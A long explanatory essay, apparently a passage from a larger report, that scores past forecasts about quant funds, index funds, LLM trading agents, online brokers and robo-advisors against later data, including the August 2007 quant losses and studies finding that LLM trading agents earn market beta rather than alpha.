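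Funds that trade often can account for a large share of trading while owning very little. In 2019, JPMorgan estimated that traditional equity fund managers made 10% of institutional trades. Yet human managers as a whole held $7 trillion to $8 trillion of American shares, against roughly $2 trillion for quantitative managers other than index funds. On these rough figures, quant funds traded each dollar they managed more than ten times as often as human managers did. The claim that machines had taken over the market was therefore true of daily trading, but humans still chose most of the actively managed shares.

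Individual investors have also increased their share of trading, which would be odd if bots had taken over the market. According to a chart described by BeInCrypto, individuals made 20% of American stock trades in the third quarter of 2025, up from about 15% before 2020. All funds together, including quant funds, made 31%.

### Returns after fees

Kelly's evidence that computers invested better was a consultants' study of funds that held large American companies. From 2001 to 2005 the median quant fund returned 5.6% a year and the median human-run fund 4.5%, while the S&P 500 index lost 0.5% a year. Both medians beat the index by at least five points a year, which is suspicious. InvestmentNews' *Active funds still struggling against passive peers, Morningstar says* reports that 65% of funds holding large American companies trailed the index in 2024, about normal for the 24 years of the SPIVA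 scorecard, S&P Dow Jones's regular comparison of funds with indexes. The consultants may have left out fees or funds that had closed.

Harvey and colleagues studied more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. They classified a fund as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "computer" or "statistical", and otherwise as discretionary, meaning that people made the daily decisions. They kept funds that had since closed and dropped the flattering past results that funds often supply when they join a database. They then calculated alpha, the usual measure of a manager's skill, by subtracting from after-fee returns whatever an investor could have earned from well-known exposures, such as holding the whole share market or buying recent winners.

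The study compared equity funds, which trade shares, with macro funds, which bet on currencies, interest rates and whole markets. The last column divides each alpha by its volatility to roughly adjust for risk.

| Fund type | Alpha a year | Volatility | Alpha ÷ volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Shares, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
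| Shares, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Harvey and colleagues conclude that investors' distrust of systematic funds is unjustified, and that systematic and human-run funds performed similarly after adjusting for volatility. All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells quant funds. In equities, where the predictions of 2007 and 2015 were boldest, systematic funds' alpha was 0.1 percentage points lower than that of human-run funds.

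The macro result depends heavily on method. Macro funds tend to gain when markets turn volatile, and because that protection normally costs money, Harvey and colleagues raise the funds' alpha for providing it. This adjustment accounts for 3.2 points of the systematic funds' 4.9% alpha and 1.3 points of the discretionary funds' 1.6%. Without it, all else equal, the alphas would be about 1.7% and 0.3%. They also left out one well-known exposure, following trends in futures prices, because it was not widely documented in 1996. They say an analysis starting in 2017 would probably include it, which would probably reduce the systematic funds' alpha further.

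Later returns have not settled the matter. An index of systematic macro funds gained 2.35% a year in the ten years to March 2026, according to UBS (2026). Most of those funds trade futures, so the index is a poor guide to quants who pick shares. Several of the best-known share-picking quants had lost heavily by September 2020, according to Taub (2020), but they gained about 11% in the first half of 2025, according to The Star's *Quant funds reap gains amid volatile market* (2025). In the first half of 2026, systematic macro funds returned 9.7%, compared with 7.5% for hedge funds as a whole, according to HFR's *Hedge Fund Industry Asset Growth Shatters Records* (2026). But human stock pickers were up 14.3% for the year by mid-October.

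### August 2007

Suppose shares that fell sharply yesterday tend to recover a little today. A fund that buys them at the open pushes their prices up, so less of the recovery is left for the next fund. Once enough funds do this, the gain no longer covers the cost of trading.

Funds start to borrow long before that point. If a pattern earns e on each dollar invested and a fund holds L dollars of positions for each dollar of its clients' money, the clients earn about L × e before costs. The fund needs an L of 2 to deliver 20% from a pattern that earns 10%, and an L of 5 once competition cuts the pattern's return to 4%. A 4% loss on the positions then costs the clients 20% of their money instead of 8%. Until such a loss happens, the clients see the same steady return in both cases.

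Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tested this account on a simple strategy, since no fund would show them a real one. Each day their program buys the previous day's losers and sells the winners short, which means betting that they will fall. The weight on each share is

w_i = −(1/N)(R_i − R_m)

where N is the number of shares, R_i is the share's return the day before, and R_m is the average return of all of them. With two shares, one up 3% and the other down 1%, the average is 1% and the weights are −1% and +1%. The bets for and against always balance, so a rise or fall in the whole market should make little difference. The strategy's profitability fell year by year after 1998, while the number of such funds and the money in them grew enormously.

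On August 7 and 8, 2007, quant funds of this kind lost heavily while the broad market barely moved. The losses continued on August 9, and prices reversed much of the way on August 10. Renaissance Technologies, which had one of the best records in the industry, told investors that a key fund was down 8.7% for the month. A Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% in a week, and the bank's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On the usual bell curve, a move that large would not be expected even once in the life of the universe, so the risk models were wrong.

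Khandani and Lo think one or more large portfolios had to sell in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage debt. Funds that had found similar patterns held similar shares, so the sales hurt them first. Those funds then cut their own positions, which hurt the others. Khandani and Lo call this explanation tentative. In their follow-up, *Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, they found signs that the selling had begun in July and lasted until the end of the year.

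Two months earlier, Kearns had warned that a fully automated system might lack the common sense to stop trading when something was going wrong. In August many funds cut their trading, which made things worse because their sales pushed prices further and they missed Friday's recovery.

Ray Dalio of the hedge fund Bridgewater told The Economist that a market discovery becomes worthless when others copy it, and then produces losses. By contrast, a program that beats a chess champion will still beat that champion next year. A forecaster in 2007 could correctly observe that quants had beaten people for five years, but investors acting on that observation would bring in the money that ended the lead. Machine-learning models also have little market data to learn from. Bryan Kelly, head of machine learning at the quant firm AQR, pointed out that several decades of monthly stock-market returns amount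 to a few hundred data points. AQR had found purely machine-made patterns that worked for a while and then "turned out to be spurious".

Human managers also crowd into the same trades. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day on which stock pickers, quants and multi-strategy funds each lost more than 0.8%, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). By mid-October 2026 it had happened three times that year, and the third time many of them held the same AI-related shares.

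### The automation that did win

An index fund doesn't rely on a trading pattern that can disappear, and it doesn't do worse when another fund copies it. All investors together own the whole market, so together they earn its return minus their costs. A fund that holds the whole market earns the market's return minus 0.03 to 0.09% a year, while active managers, who choose their investments, often charge 20 times as much. The average dollar under active management must therefore trail the index by about the difference in cost, however clever the managers are. Over the 15 years to the end of 2024, there was no category of fund in the SPIVA scorecard in which most active managers beat their index.

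In February 2017 the credit-rating agency Moody's forecast that passive funds would overtake active ones in the United States between 2021 and 2024, "at the latest", according to Reuters (2017). Passive funds then had 28.5% of the market. Moody's analyst Stephen Tu described the change as the adoption of a new technology, according to IR Magazine's *Passive investing to overtake active by 2024 or sooner* (2017). Moody's combined linear regression with a diffusion model, a family of curves that includes the S-curve, according to ETF Strategy's *Passive investing to overtake active in US by 2024, finds Moody's* (2017).

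Moody's forecast that passive funds would overtake active funds came true on the last day of 2023. Rozen (2024), in *Index Funds Overtake Active Funds In Major Milestone*, gives $13.252 trillion for passive mutual funds and ETFs and $13.244 trillion for active ones. Less than four weeks earlier, the research firm Cerulli had predicted in *The Battle of Passive vs. Active Reaches New Milestone* (2023) that this would happen in early 2024. ValueWalk's *Moody's Declares Passive Investments Will Surpass Active in 2021* kept only the earliest year of Moody's range, which made a correct forecast look nearly three years early.

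The date when passive funds overtook active ones depends on which funds are counted. Among funds that hold American shares, passive assets passed active in August 2019, according to the research firm Morningstar. Among share funds worldwide, they did so in 2023, according to Reuters' *Global passive equity funds' assets eclipsed active in 2023 for first time* (2024). Moody's was forecasting the whole American fund market, so December 2023 is the fair date against which to test its forecast.

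Extending a trend usually fails, and it worked here for reasons that one can check. Call passive assets P and active assets A. Both groups hold much the same securities, so a boom or a crash changes P and A by similar proportions and leaves P/A almost alone. Only the movement of money between them matters. If passive funds take in a share p of their assets each year and active funds lose a share a of theirs, then

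years until passive overtakes active ≈ ln(A/P) / (p + a)

In 2016 American passive funds took in $505 billion and active funds lost $340 billion, according to Funds Europe (2017). Moody's put passive assets at $6 trillion worldwide, so the American part was smaller. If it was $5 trillion, inflows were adding 10.1% a year to passive assets and outflows were taking 2.7% a year from active assets. With passive funds at 28.5% of the total, active funds held 2.5 times as much, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.92. Dividing 0.92 by the sum of the two rates gives 7.2 years for passive assets to catch up with active ones, or early 2024. If all $6 trillion had been American, it would have taken 8.6 years, or until the middle of 2025. An estimate based on one year's flows would have been within about 18 months of the actual date.

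Flows into passive funds could have changed, but savers had little reason to change course. Active funds continued to charge more than index funds and return less. A saver can also switch to an index fund without waiting for anyone else to move, so there was no threshold like the one that kept Frankfurt's share of Bund trading at 30% for years. The forecast also covered the middle of the S-curve, which is close to a straight line. Passive funds held about 25% of American fund assets around 2013, over 30% in 2015 and 50% at the end of 2023, a steady gain of close to 2.5 percentage points a year.

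Predicting how far index funds would grow was harder. In the mid-1990s a Morningstar columnist suggested that they might someday hold as much as 30% of the industry's assets, and a money magazine thought the idea daring enough to print as a pull quote. In *Index funds have officially won*, the same columnist expects that they will almost certainly pass 70% within the next decade. At 2.5 percentage points a year, they would reach that share around 2032. Cerulli, though, saw signs that the shift might be slowing, as active managers moved into products other than mutual funds.

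Index funds, which follow a rule to buy every company on a list, displaced more fund managers than any other kind of program. By 2019 they held about half of the professionally managed money in American shares, while human managers held 35 to 40%.

### Language models as investors

Since 2023, researchers have built trading agents around large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The agent gives the model prices, indicators and news, the model outputs orders, and a simulator or broker carries them out. Many published systems report returns well above the market's, almost always in backtests, which run the strategy on past prices. The model's training data can include information about the test period, so these returns may reflect memorized outcomes rather than an ability to predict prices.

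In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared two half-years in which the American technology index rose by about the same amount, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The agents' total returns were 50 to 72% lower in the later period, which the model could not have read about. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return per unit of risk, were 51 to 62% lower. Three leading models also answered 2,000 questions about market events in 2022 and early 2023, and scored 85 to 93% depending on the type of question. When the researchers altered the news and prices they gave the agents, 69 to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

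Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. People designed these agents after 2021 and could have chosen rules that suited the years they tested, an old problem with backtests. Li and colleagues were also proposing their own system as the solution. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 such studies, adds that news-retrieval tools can give the model articles published after the simulated date. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that the bias from knowing the future is modest for the simpler task of forecasting returns from news, so language models look more dependable as analysts than as traders.

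Early tests on fresh data gave mixed results. *StockBench* (2025) covered four months after the models' training had ended. Buying and holding the shares returned 0.4%, while most of the models did better and several made more than 2%. The models' worst losses were also smaller, at 11 to 14% for the best of them against 15.2% for buying and holding. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which ran agents live on shares and cryptocurrencies, reports that they often beat buying and holding, though results varied a lot between agents. In the 50 live days of *LiveTradeBench* (2025), success in one market did not carry over to another, and models that scored higher on general tests of AI ability did not trade better. All these periods are short. An agent that keeps half its money in cash will beat a flat or falling market without any skill, and even four months is too short to rule out that explanation.

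Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, separated beta, the return from simply being in the market, from alpha, the return beyond that. Six models from four companies traded 56 large American shares through the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022, and January to November 2026. They made decisions once every five trading days using only headlines published before the market closed, and traded at the next morning's prices with realistic costs. None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha. A single run is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14% a year would be statistically significant, so the average across runs, −2.3% a year, is better evidence.

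Wang then replaced each stock that a model traded with a random one from the same industry, and repeated this a thousand times. The models ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with an average of the 50th for a run without skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on a single run mostly reflects luck.

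Three of the models finished training before 2026. In runs that hid the companies' names, they returned 6.3%, 7.2% and −0.6% in that period, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1%. For earlier years, memory clearly affected the results. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 would be a perfect ranking). For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is statistically hard to distinguish from zero.

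The models followed a familiar pattern in 2020, with 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A trend-following rule without AI made 67.4% that year, more than any of the models. The models did follow instructions well. Adding one sentence that told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut its share in stocks by 30 percentage points on average, and the cut appeared in all six comparisons.

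Wang tested small and mid-size models on the world's most closely watched shares, using public news. A stronger model with private data might do better, and quant firms have both. In November 2026, Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* still named data, infrastructure and capital as the factors that decide who succeeds.

In 2007 Dhar called language one of the biggest gulfs between human and computer intelligence and said that closing it would mean big money for Wall Street. Language models have largely closed it. Wang's agents read headlines and bought the shares with the best news scores, but those scores had almost no correlation with the shares' performance over the next five days (a rank correlation of 0.004). When Wang removed the headlines, the agents earned about as much as before. Wang could measure no further price gain beyond an hour after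 a headline appeared.

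## How far off were the forecasts for online brokers and robo-advisors?

Index funds made it cheap to own the whole market, but savers still have to decide how to split their money between shares and bonds. A human adviser typically charges 1% a year for help with this and other things, and a robo-advisor charges about 0.25%. In 2015 and 2016, consultants and research firms forecast that robo-advisors would manage anywhere from $255 billion to $8 trillion by 2020. The firms disagreed partly about growth but mostly about what to count. In the late 1990s, similar firms had made the same kind of forecast about online share dealing.

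### Online share dealing

At the end of 1998, American online brokers held $415 billion for their customers. Jupiter Communications, an internet research firm, expected them to hold more than $3 trillion by the end of 2003, according to ClickZ's *Online Brokerages to Lead Finance Sector*. It also expected households trading online to rise from 4.3 million to 20.3 million. Recent growth made these forecasts look reasonable. The SEC's *On-Line Brokerage* (1999) repeats the asset forecast and counts 9.7 million online accounts in mid-1999, up from 3.7 million in 1997.

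Other forecasters were just as bullish. CBS News reported that the research firm IDC expected 30% of individual investors to trade online in 2002, up from 8% around 1998. Barber and Odean's *The Internet and the Investor* cites a projection of more than 42 million accounts by 2003. After surveying investors, Gomez Advisors and Harris Interactive predicted that the number online would "soon" more than triple to 16.28 million, according to InternetNews' *Online Investing Poised for Continued Growth* (1999), but that forecast can't be scored because it has no deadline.

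Share prices began to fall in the spring of 2000, and online trading sites lost nearly 20% of their visitors between March and July. Jupiter responded by raising its forecast to $3.7 trillion for 2003 and $5.4 trillion for 2005, according to ClickZ's *Online Investing Expected to Weather the Storm*. But the business shrank, and by 2003 the number of online brokers had fallen from more than 200 to fewer than 75, according to InternetNews' *E*Trade Says Online Trading Picking Up*. In June 2005 Celent (2005) estimated that trading by individuals was still 21% below its 2000 peak, and that online brokers were using at most 35% of their capacity.

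The best evidence on customers is a large survey of people who owned shares or share funds. In 2004, 14% of them bought or sold online, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Equity Ownership in America, 2005* (2005). The survey's appendices, in SIFMA's *Equity Ownership in America, 2005* (2005), show that 34% of those who traded in 2001 used the internet. Since 40% of owners traded that year, the share of all owners who traded online was also about 14% in 2001. IDC's forecast of 30% for 2002 was therefore roughly double the real figure.

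Jupiter's forecast of 20.3 million online trading households is harder to score because some households open an online account and then don't use it. About 57 million American households owned shares in 2005, and 14% of them, or 8 million, traded online. Among all share owners, 60% made no trade in 2004. If online customers were just as inactive, 8 million trading households would mean 20 million with accounts, almost exactly Jupiter's figure. They were probably more active, because keen traders moved online first. The ratio of outcome to forecast is therefore between 0.4 and 1, depending on whether an "online trading household" has to trade.

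The asset forecast probably did worse, though the evidence is incomplete. In April 2004 Schwab, E*Trade and Ameritrade held $1.14 trillion, according to The Daily Record (2004), but $996 billion of that was Schwab's total client assets, including those of clients who didn't trade online. For Jupiter's forecast to come true, other large brokers, such as Fidelity, would have needed nearly $2 trillion in online accounts. Some of the shortfall came from share prices, which affect the value of client assets.

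NYU Stern's *A Letter from the Dean* puts the number of accounts at about 18 million at the end of 2000 and argues that growth might not last because many of the most active investors had already switched. Reaching 42 million by the end of 2003 would have required growth of 33% a year.

The surviving brokers still did well. From 2001, pretax profits at the three big discount brokers grew by an average of almost 29% a year, compared with 11% at the biggest full-service firms, according to a Merrill Lynch analyst quoted by Keoun (2006). Forecasters in 1999 were right that online trading would be a large and profitable business, but most expected too many customers too soon.

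### What a robo-advisor does

The SEC had noticed in 1999 that brokers were developing automated but personalized advice. The start-ups that sold it directly to savers became well known only in the early 2010s. Most of their services work in much the same way:

1. The customer answers questions about goals, the time until they need the money, and how much loss they could tolerate.
2. A program assigns the customer to a ready-made mix of investments. Schwab has 12 risk profiles, and the start-up Wealthfront has 20 risk levels.
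3. The program buys a handful of cheap funds, usually ETFs that track an index.
4. When market movements push the mix too far from its target, the program trades to restore it. Vanguard's does this after a drift of more than 5 percentage points.

Suppose a customer has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and shares rise 30%. The shares are now worth $7,800 out of $11,800, or 66%, above the 60% target. The program sells $720 of shares and buys bonds with the money. Many services also sell investments that have fallen in value to reduce the customer's tax bill, and put the money into similar ones.

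Computers could do all of this in 2015, and even in 1999. Forecasters were predicting adoption, which depended on how many savers would hand over their money.

### Six forecasts for 2020

In June 2015 the management consultancy A.T. Kearney published the most quoted forecast, which was that American robo-advisors would manage $2.2 trillion by 2020, or 5.6% of the country's investable assets. In November the research firm Cerulli forecast $489 billion, as reported in InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015).

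The Swiss firm MyPrivateBanking published three forecasts in about a year of the assets robo-advisors would manage worldwide. The first was $255 billion within five years (Wessel 2015, *The Algorithm Who Advised Me*), and the second was $450 billion by 2020 (Burroughes 2015, *The Onward March Of Robo-Advisors Is Already Making Itself Felt*). The third, in February 2016, was $3.7 trillion for "hybrid" services, which combine the software with human advisers (Burroughes 2016, *Industry Researchers Discover New Sub-Species*). BI Intelligence, the research arm of Business Insider, made the largest forecast. It expected robo-advisors to manage about 10% of the world's professionally managed assets, or around $8 trillion (Business Insider, *The Robo-Advising Report*).

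| Forecaster | Forecast for 2020 | Starting point | Implied growth a year | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyPrivateBanking, first | $255 billion, world | $14 billion, end of 2014 | 79% | Robo-advisors only |
| MyPrivateBanking, March 2015 | $450 billion, world | $20 billion, end of 2015 | 86% | Excludes established wealth managers |
| A.T. Kearney, June 2015 | $2.2 trillion, US | $0.3 trillion, 2016 | 68% | No conversation with a person |
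| Cerulli, November 2015 | $489 billion, US | $18.7 billion, 2015 | 92% | Start-ups and established firms; people allowed |
| MyPrivateBanking, February 2016 | $3.7 trillion, world | – | – | Hybrids |
| BI Intelligence | $8 trillion, world | 10% of all managed assets | – | Start-ups and established firms |

### Where A.T. Kearney's $2.2 trillion came from

A.T. Kearney surveyed 4,000 American consumers. Only 20% had heard of robo-advisors, so the firm had to describe the service to them. Regan (2015), in *Ai investment "advisors" to manage over $2 Trillion by 2020*, reproduces the description, which promised a personalized portfolio, managed online, without the customer having to talk to anyone. InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015) gives the answers on how likely people were to use it:

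| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely likely | 4% |
| Very likely | 10% |
| Likely | 19% |
| Somewhat likely | 36% |
| Not at all likely | 31% |

The headline counts "somewhat likely" as likely, which is generous for a product that most respondents had just learned about. It may also leave out half of the sample. Euromoney's *Fintech* reports that almost half of the 4,000 had some interest, and that 70% of those might use the service. That 70% is close to the 69% who gave one of the four positive answers, so the two figures may describe the same people. If they do, only about 7% of all consumers were very or extremely likely to use a robo-advisor. Assuming those consumers were as rich as everyone else, they would have had to move 80% of their money to robo-advisors within five years for the forecast to come true.

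The dollar figures came from a simulation model. A.T. Kearney expected half of the money to come from existing investments and half from money not yet invested. BI Intelligence thought people who didn't already invest would supply less than 1% of robo-advisors' assets. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, since people who already invest also have savings in the bank.

A.T. Kearney defended its forecast growth rate for robo-advisors by comparing them with ETFs, whose share of American investable assets rose from 0.2% in 1999 to 4.9% in 2013, or about 26% a year. It expected the robo-advisors' share to grow faster, from 0.5% to 5.6% in the five years to 2020, or 62% a year, because information now travelled faster. At the ETFs' growth rate, robo-advisors would have reached 1.6% in 2020, or about $620 billion.

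The starting share of 0.5% was also wrong. If 5.6% of investable assets is $2.2 trillion, 0.5% is about $200 billion. Cerulli counted $18.7 billion that year, and Financial Planning's *Your Industry Is Being Disrupted* quotes an estimate that the top robo-advisors had less than 0.1% of a $33 trillion market. A.T. Kearney's own *The $20 billion impact of the new fiduciary rule* (2016) put robo-advisors' 2015 assets below $100 billion.

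### Same growth, different start

Cerulli assumed much faster growth than A.T. Kearney and still arrived at less than a quarter of its total. Going from $18.7 billion to $489 billion means multiplying by 26 in five years:

(489 / 18.7)^(1/5) − 1 = 92% a year

A.T. Kearney's forecast of 68% annual growth covers only four years, because its yearly figures in KPMG's *Robo advising* (2016) start at $0.3 trillion in 2016. Four years of growth at that rate multiplies the starting figure by about 8. Cerulli's figure for 2016 is $36 billion, about an eighth of A.T. Kearney's.

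Combining A.T. Kearney's starting figure with Cerulli's growth gives almost $3.8 trillion in 2020. Combining Cerulli's 2015 starting figure with A.T. Kearney's growth gives $250 billion, almost exactly MyPrivateBanking's first forecast. So most of the gap between $489 billion and $2.2 trillion was already there in 2016, as a disagreement about how much robo-advisors managed at the time. Someone reading the forecasts in 2015 could have checked the starting figures by adding up the robo-advisors' published assets.

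The growth rates still got the attention. Wealth Professional called Cerulli's 92% scary and A.T. Kearney's forecast scarier. In 2016, A.T. Kearney partner Bob Hedges told Greenwood that consumer interest was double what the firm had expected a year earlier. The firm had measured interest from the start, rather than how much money consumers invested.

### How the forecasts did

Morningstar (2025) estimates that American digital advice services had $634 billion to $754 billion in assets in 2024, or 1.7 to 2.0% of the $36.8 trillion retail market. A.T. Kearney had expected their share to reach 2.7% by 2018. In dollars, the services were six or seven years behind, because A.T. Kearney's forecast path reaches their 2024 level between 2017 and 2018.

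Cerulli's forecast was much more accurate. If digital advice assets grew 3% to 15% a year after 2020, Morningstar's range implies that they totaled $360 billion to $670 billion in 2020. Cerulli forecast $489 billion, near the middle of that range. Its definition was also the closest to Morningstar's, since both count established firms and services where customers can speak to a person.

MyPrivateBanking's first two forecasts covered only specialist robo-advisors. Wealthfront, one of the largest, managed $20 billion at the end of 2019, according to CFA Institute's *2020 US Wealth Management Outlook* (2020). It would have taken about 13 firms of that size to reach $255 billion and more than 20 to reach $450 billion, but there were far fewer.

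The worldwide forecasts missed by so much that a rough estimate of the actual total is enough to judge them. MyPrivateBanking estimated in 2015 that American firms held 79% of robo-advisors' assets. If they still held that share in 2024, the world total was $800 billion to $950 billion.

| Forecast for 2020 | Nearest outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A.T. Kearney, $2.2 trillion | $634–754 billion in 2024 | 0.29–0.34, four years after the deadline |
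| A.T. Kearney, 5.6% of assets | 1.7–2.0% in 2024 | 0.31–0.37, four years after the deadline |
| Cerulli, $489 billion | $360–670 billion in 2020 (estimate) | 0.7–1.4 |
| MyPrivateBanking, $255 billion for specialists | Wealthfront at $20 billion | Almost certainly not reached |
| MyPrivateBanking, $3.7 trillion for hybrids | $800–950 billion in 2024 (estimate) | 0.22–0.26, four years after the deadline |
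| BI Intelligence, $8 trillion | $800–950 billion in 2024 (estimate) | 0.10–0.12, four years after the deadline |

Two forecasts with a 2025 deadline look no better. MyPrivateBanking expected hybrids to hold $16.3 trillion worldwide by then. In late 2018, Schwab reported that about 60% of American consumers expected to be using a robo-advisor by 2025. That would be more than 150 million adults, holding an average of less than $5,000 each by Morningstar's higher figure. This is possible, but no provider seems to have seen that many users.

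Robo-advisor assets grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2024, going by Cerulli's figure of $18.7 billion for 2015 and Morningstar's total for 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same services. Morningstar still opens its report by saying that the great robo-advisor disruption never arrived.

### What happens when people are included

A.T. Kearney asked its respondents about a service with no human contact, but the $634 billion to $754 billion includes services whose customers can call an adviser. For some of these services, the premium version adds little else. By the end of 2024, Morningstar found only one sizable American robo-advisor that didn't let customers talk to a person. The ratio would therefore be far below 0.3 under A.T. Kearney's definition.

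Counting those services also brings in money that only moved within the same firm. Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid with a 0.30% fee, was the biggest service of this kind in 2015. KPMG reports that almost half of its assets came from customers Vanguard had moved from an older advice service that charged 0.70%. These transfers added billions of dollars to the "robo-advisor" total, although the customers had not chosen a machine over a person.

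A count of the assets managed by robo-advisors can pass $1 trillion without being wrong, depending on what it includes. Adding other countries brings the American total to nearly $1 trillion. Including workplace retirement accounts would raise it further, as firms such as Financial Engines were running employees' portfolios by computer years before the start-ups existed. So would including the clients of ordinary advisers who use robo software. UBS, for example, hired the start-up SigFig to build tools for its 7,000 advisers. If every adviser with good software is counted, the "automated" share of advice approaches 100%.

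### Living on a quarter of one percent

A fee of 0.25% brings in $25 a year on a $10,000 account. Out of that the firm has to pay for its staff and its computers, and it has to recover whatever it spent on advertising to win the customer. If winning a customer costs A, looking after one costs c a year, the fee is f and the balance is B, then

years to recover the cost = A / (fB − c)

These cases are invented but plausible, with c at $20 a year. In one column the firm spends $300 to acquire each new customer, and in the other it spends $30 to sell to each existing one.

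| Balance | Yearly fee at 0.25% | New customer ($300) | Existing customer ($30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $12.50 | Never | Never |
| $20,000 | $50 | 10 years | 1 year |
| $50,000 | $125 | 2.9 years | 0.3 years |
| $100,000 | $250 | 1.3 years | 0.1 years |

Robo-advisors appealed most to young people, who had decades of saving ahead of them but not much money yet. CB Insights found that 60% of users were millennials, and 60% of Wealthfront's customers were under 35 in 2016.

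Current prices show the same problem. Betterment, another of the original start-ups, charges $4 a month on accounts below $20,000 unless the customer commits to regular deposits. That is $48 a year, or nearly 1% of a $5,000 account, which is roughly the rate a human adviser charges. Acorns, which invests people's spare change, has an average account of about $1,425 by Morningstar's estimate. Its cheapest plan costs $36 a year, or 2.5% of that average balance.

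Investors in the start-ups bore the cost of the delay. Betterment had $3 billion under management in November 2015, which would bring in about $7.5 million a year at a 0.25% fee. By the following spring it had raised $205 million in total, and its backers valued it at $700 million, according to Steves, in *Will robo-advisory firms survive sharing the market with big banks?*. That valuation made sense only if assets were about to multiply, so the backers were in effect betting on forecasts like A.T. Kearney's. Even in 2024, a 0.25% fee on Morningstar's higher total for assets would bring the whole American industry less than $2 billion a year. A.T. Kearney's 2016 figures imply that the four big brokerage houses, including Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, were taking in around $50 billion a year.

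### Established firms copy the product

In 2015, KPMG asked 1,500 bank customers which online advice services they had heard of. Between 8% and 15% knew each of SigFig, Betterment, Wealthfront and FutureAdvisor, while about half knew Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which was only months old. A.T. Kearney had found that just one consumer in five knew of robo-advisors at all, so most of the people who knew Schwab's service were probably recognizing the company's name, and a start-up has to spend money to become that well known.

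Established firms can also make money from sources other than advice fees. Schwab charges no advice fee on its basic service, but it keeps between 6% and 30% of each portfolio in cash and profits from the deposits. It paid $187 million over its past disclosures about these cash holdings. Fidelity charges nothing on accounts up to $25,000 and invests them in its own funds. Vanguard's automated service costs as little as 0.20% a year, including fund fees.

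Some forecasters correctly expected established firms to overtake the start-ups. Steffen Binder of MyPrivateBanking told a conference in 2015 that this would happen within five years, according to Financial Planning. Cerulli's Tom O'Shea expected the big firms to bring most of the growth, and BI Intelligence warned that start-ups would find it hard to grow. Rebecca Lynn, a venture capitalist who had backed FutureAdvisor, disagreed, telling Euromoney that banks would struggle because consumers disliked them. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, bought FutureAdvisor in the summer of 2015 for a reported $150 million to $200 million, and in 2023 it sold what was left of the consumer business to a wealth manager.

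Being large was not enough, though. In late 2019 Forrester (2019) observed that many robo-advisors had already failed and that established firms were still piling in, and warned them against a "build it and they will come" strategy. Several found out for themselves:

- JPMorgan closed its robo-advisor in December 2023 because too few people wanted it.
- Goldman Sachs sold the accounts of its service, Marcus Invest, to Betterment in April 2024.
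- UBS agreed to buy Wealthfront and dropped the deal nine months later, in September 2022. At the end of 2024 it still had a robo-advisor of its own, at 0.75% a year, but Morningstar couldn't tell how it fitted into the bank's plans.
- Morgan Stanley phased out its own service after it bought E-Trade in 2020, and kept E-Trade's.

These banks had brands, branches and millions of customers. Going by the "existing customer" column in my table, they should have had an advantage, but a bank with human advisers also loses fees each time a client moves to the cheaper service. A client with $100,000 who goes from 1% to 0.25% costs the bank $750 a year. Vanguard and Schwab accepted that loss early, and they had less to lose because much of their business came from people who had never paid 1%.

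In October 2016 A.T. Kearney predicted that a new federal rule would push an extra $250 billion into robo-advisors by 2020. The rule required advisers to act in the best interests of people saving for retirement. A.T. Kearney expected brokers to drop small accounts that were no longer profitable, and those customers to move to robo-advisors. It wrote in its slides that the rule was "here to stay", but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018.

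### What customers wanted, and what they got

There was already evidence in 2015 that most people wanted some human involvement. Financial Planning summarized two surveys. In a Wells Fargo and Gallup poll, just over 1,000 investors liked digital tools but clearly leaned towards human advice, and in a Schwab survey every generation, including millennials, wanted access to a person. In KPMG's survey, being able to consult an adviser was the third most attractive feature of an online service. Citigroup's analysts concluded that robo-advice would make human advisers more productive rather than replace them, and that wealthier clients would always want to meet someone face to face.

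Citigroup's view has held up well so far. Traditional advisers still charge about 1%, so the price war that A.T. Kearney thought might cost the industry as much as $90 billion by 2020 didn't happen. About 300,000 Americans were still working as personal financial advisers in 2025. Morningstar writes that advisers used to pick shares and funds, but now earn their fee mostly by advising on insurance, estates and tax. Hedges told Greenwood much the same in 2016 and wondered whether people would pay for such conversations once the investment part became cheap, which they have.

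For those who did switch, lower fees could add about $34,000 over 20 years to a $100,000 portfolio earning 5% a year before fees. The portfolio would grow to about $219,000 with a 1% annual fee and about $253,000 with a 0.25% fee. This assumes that the investments are the same and that the human adviser added nothing else, such as talking the client out of selling in a crash.

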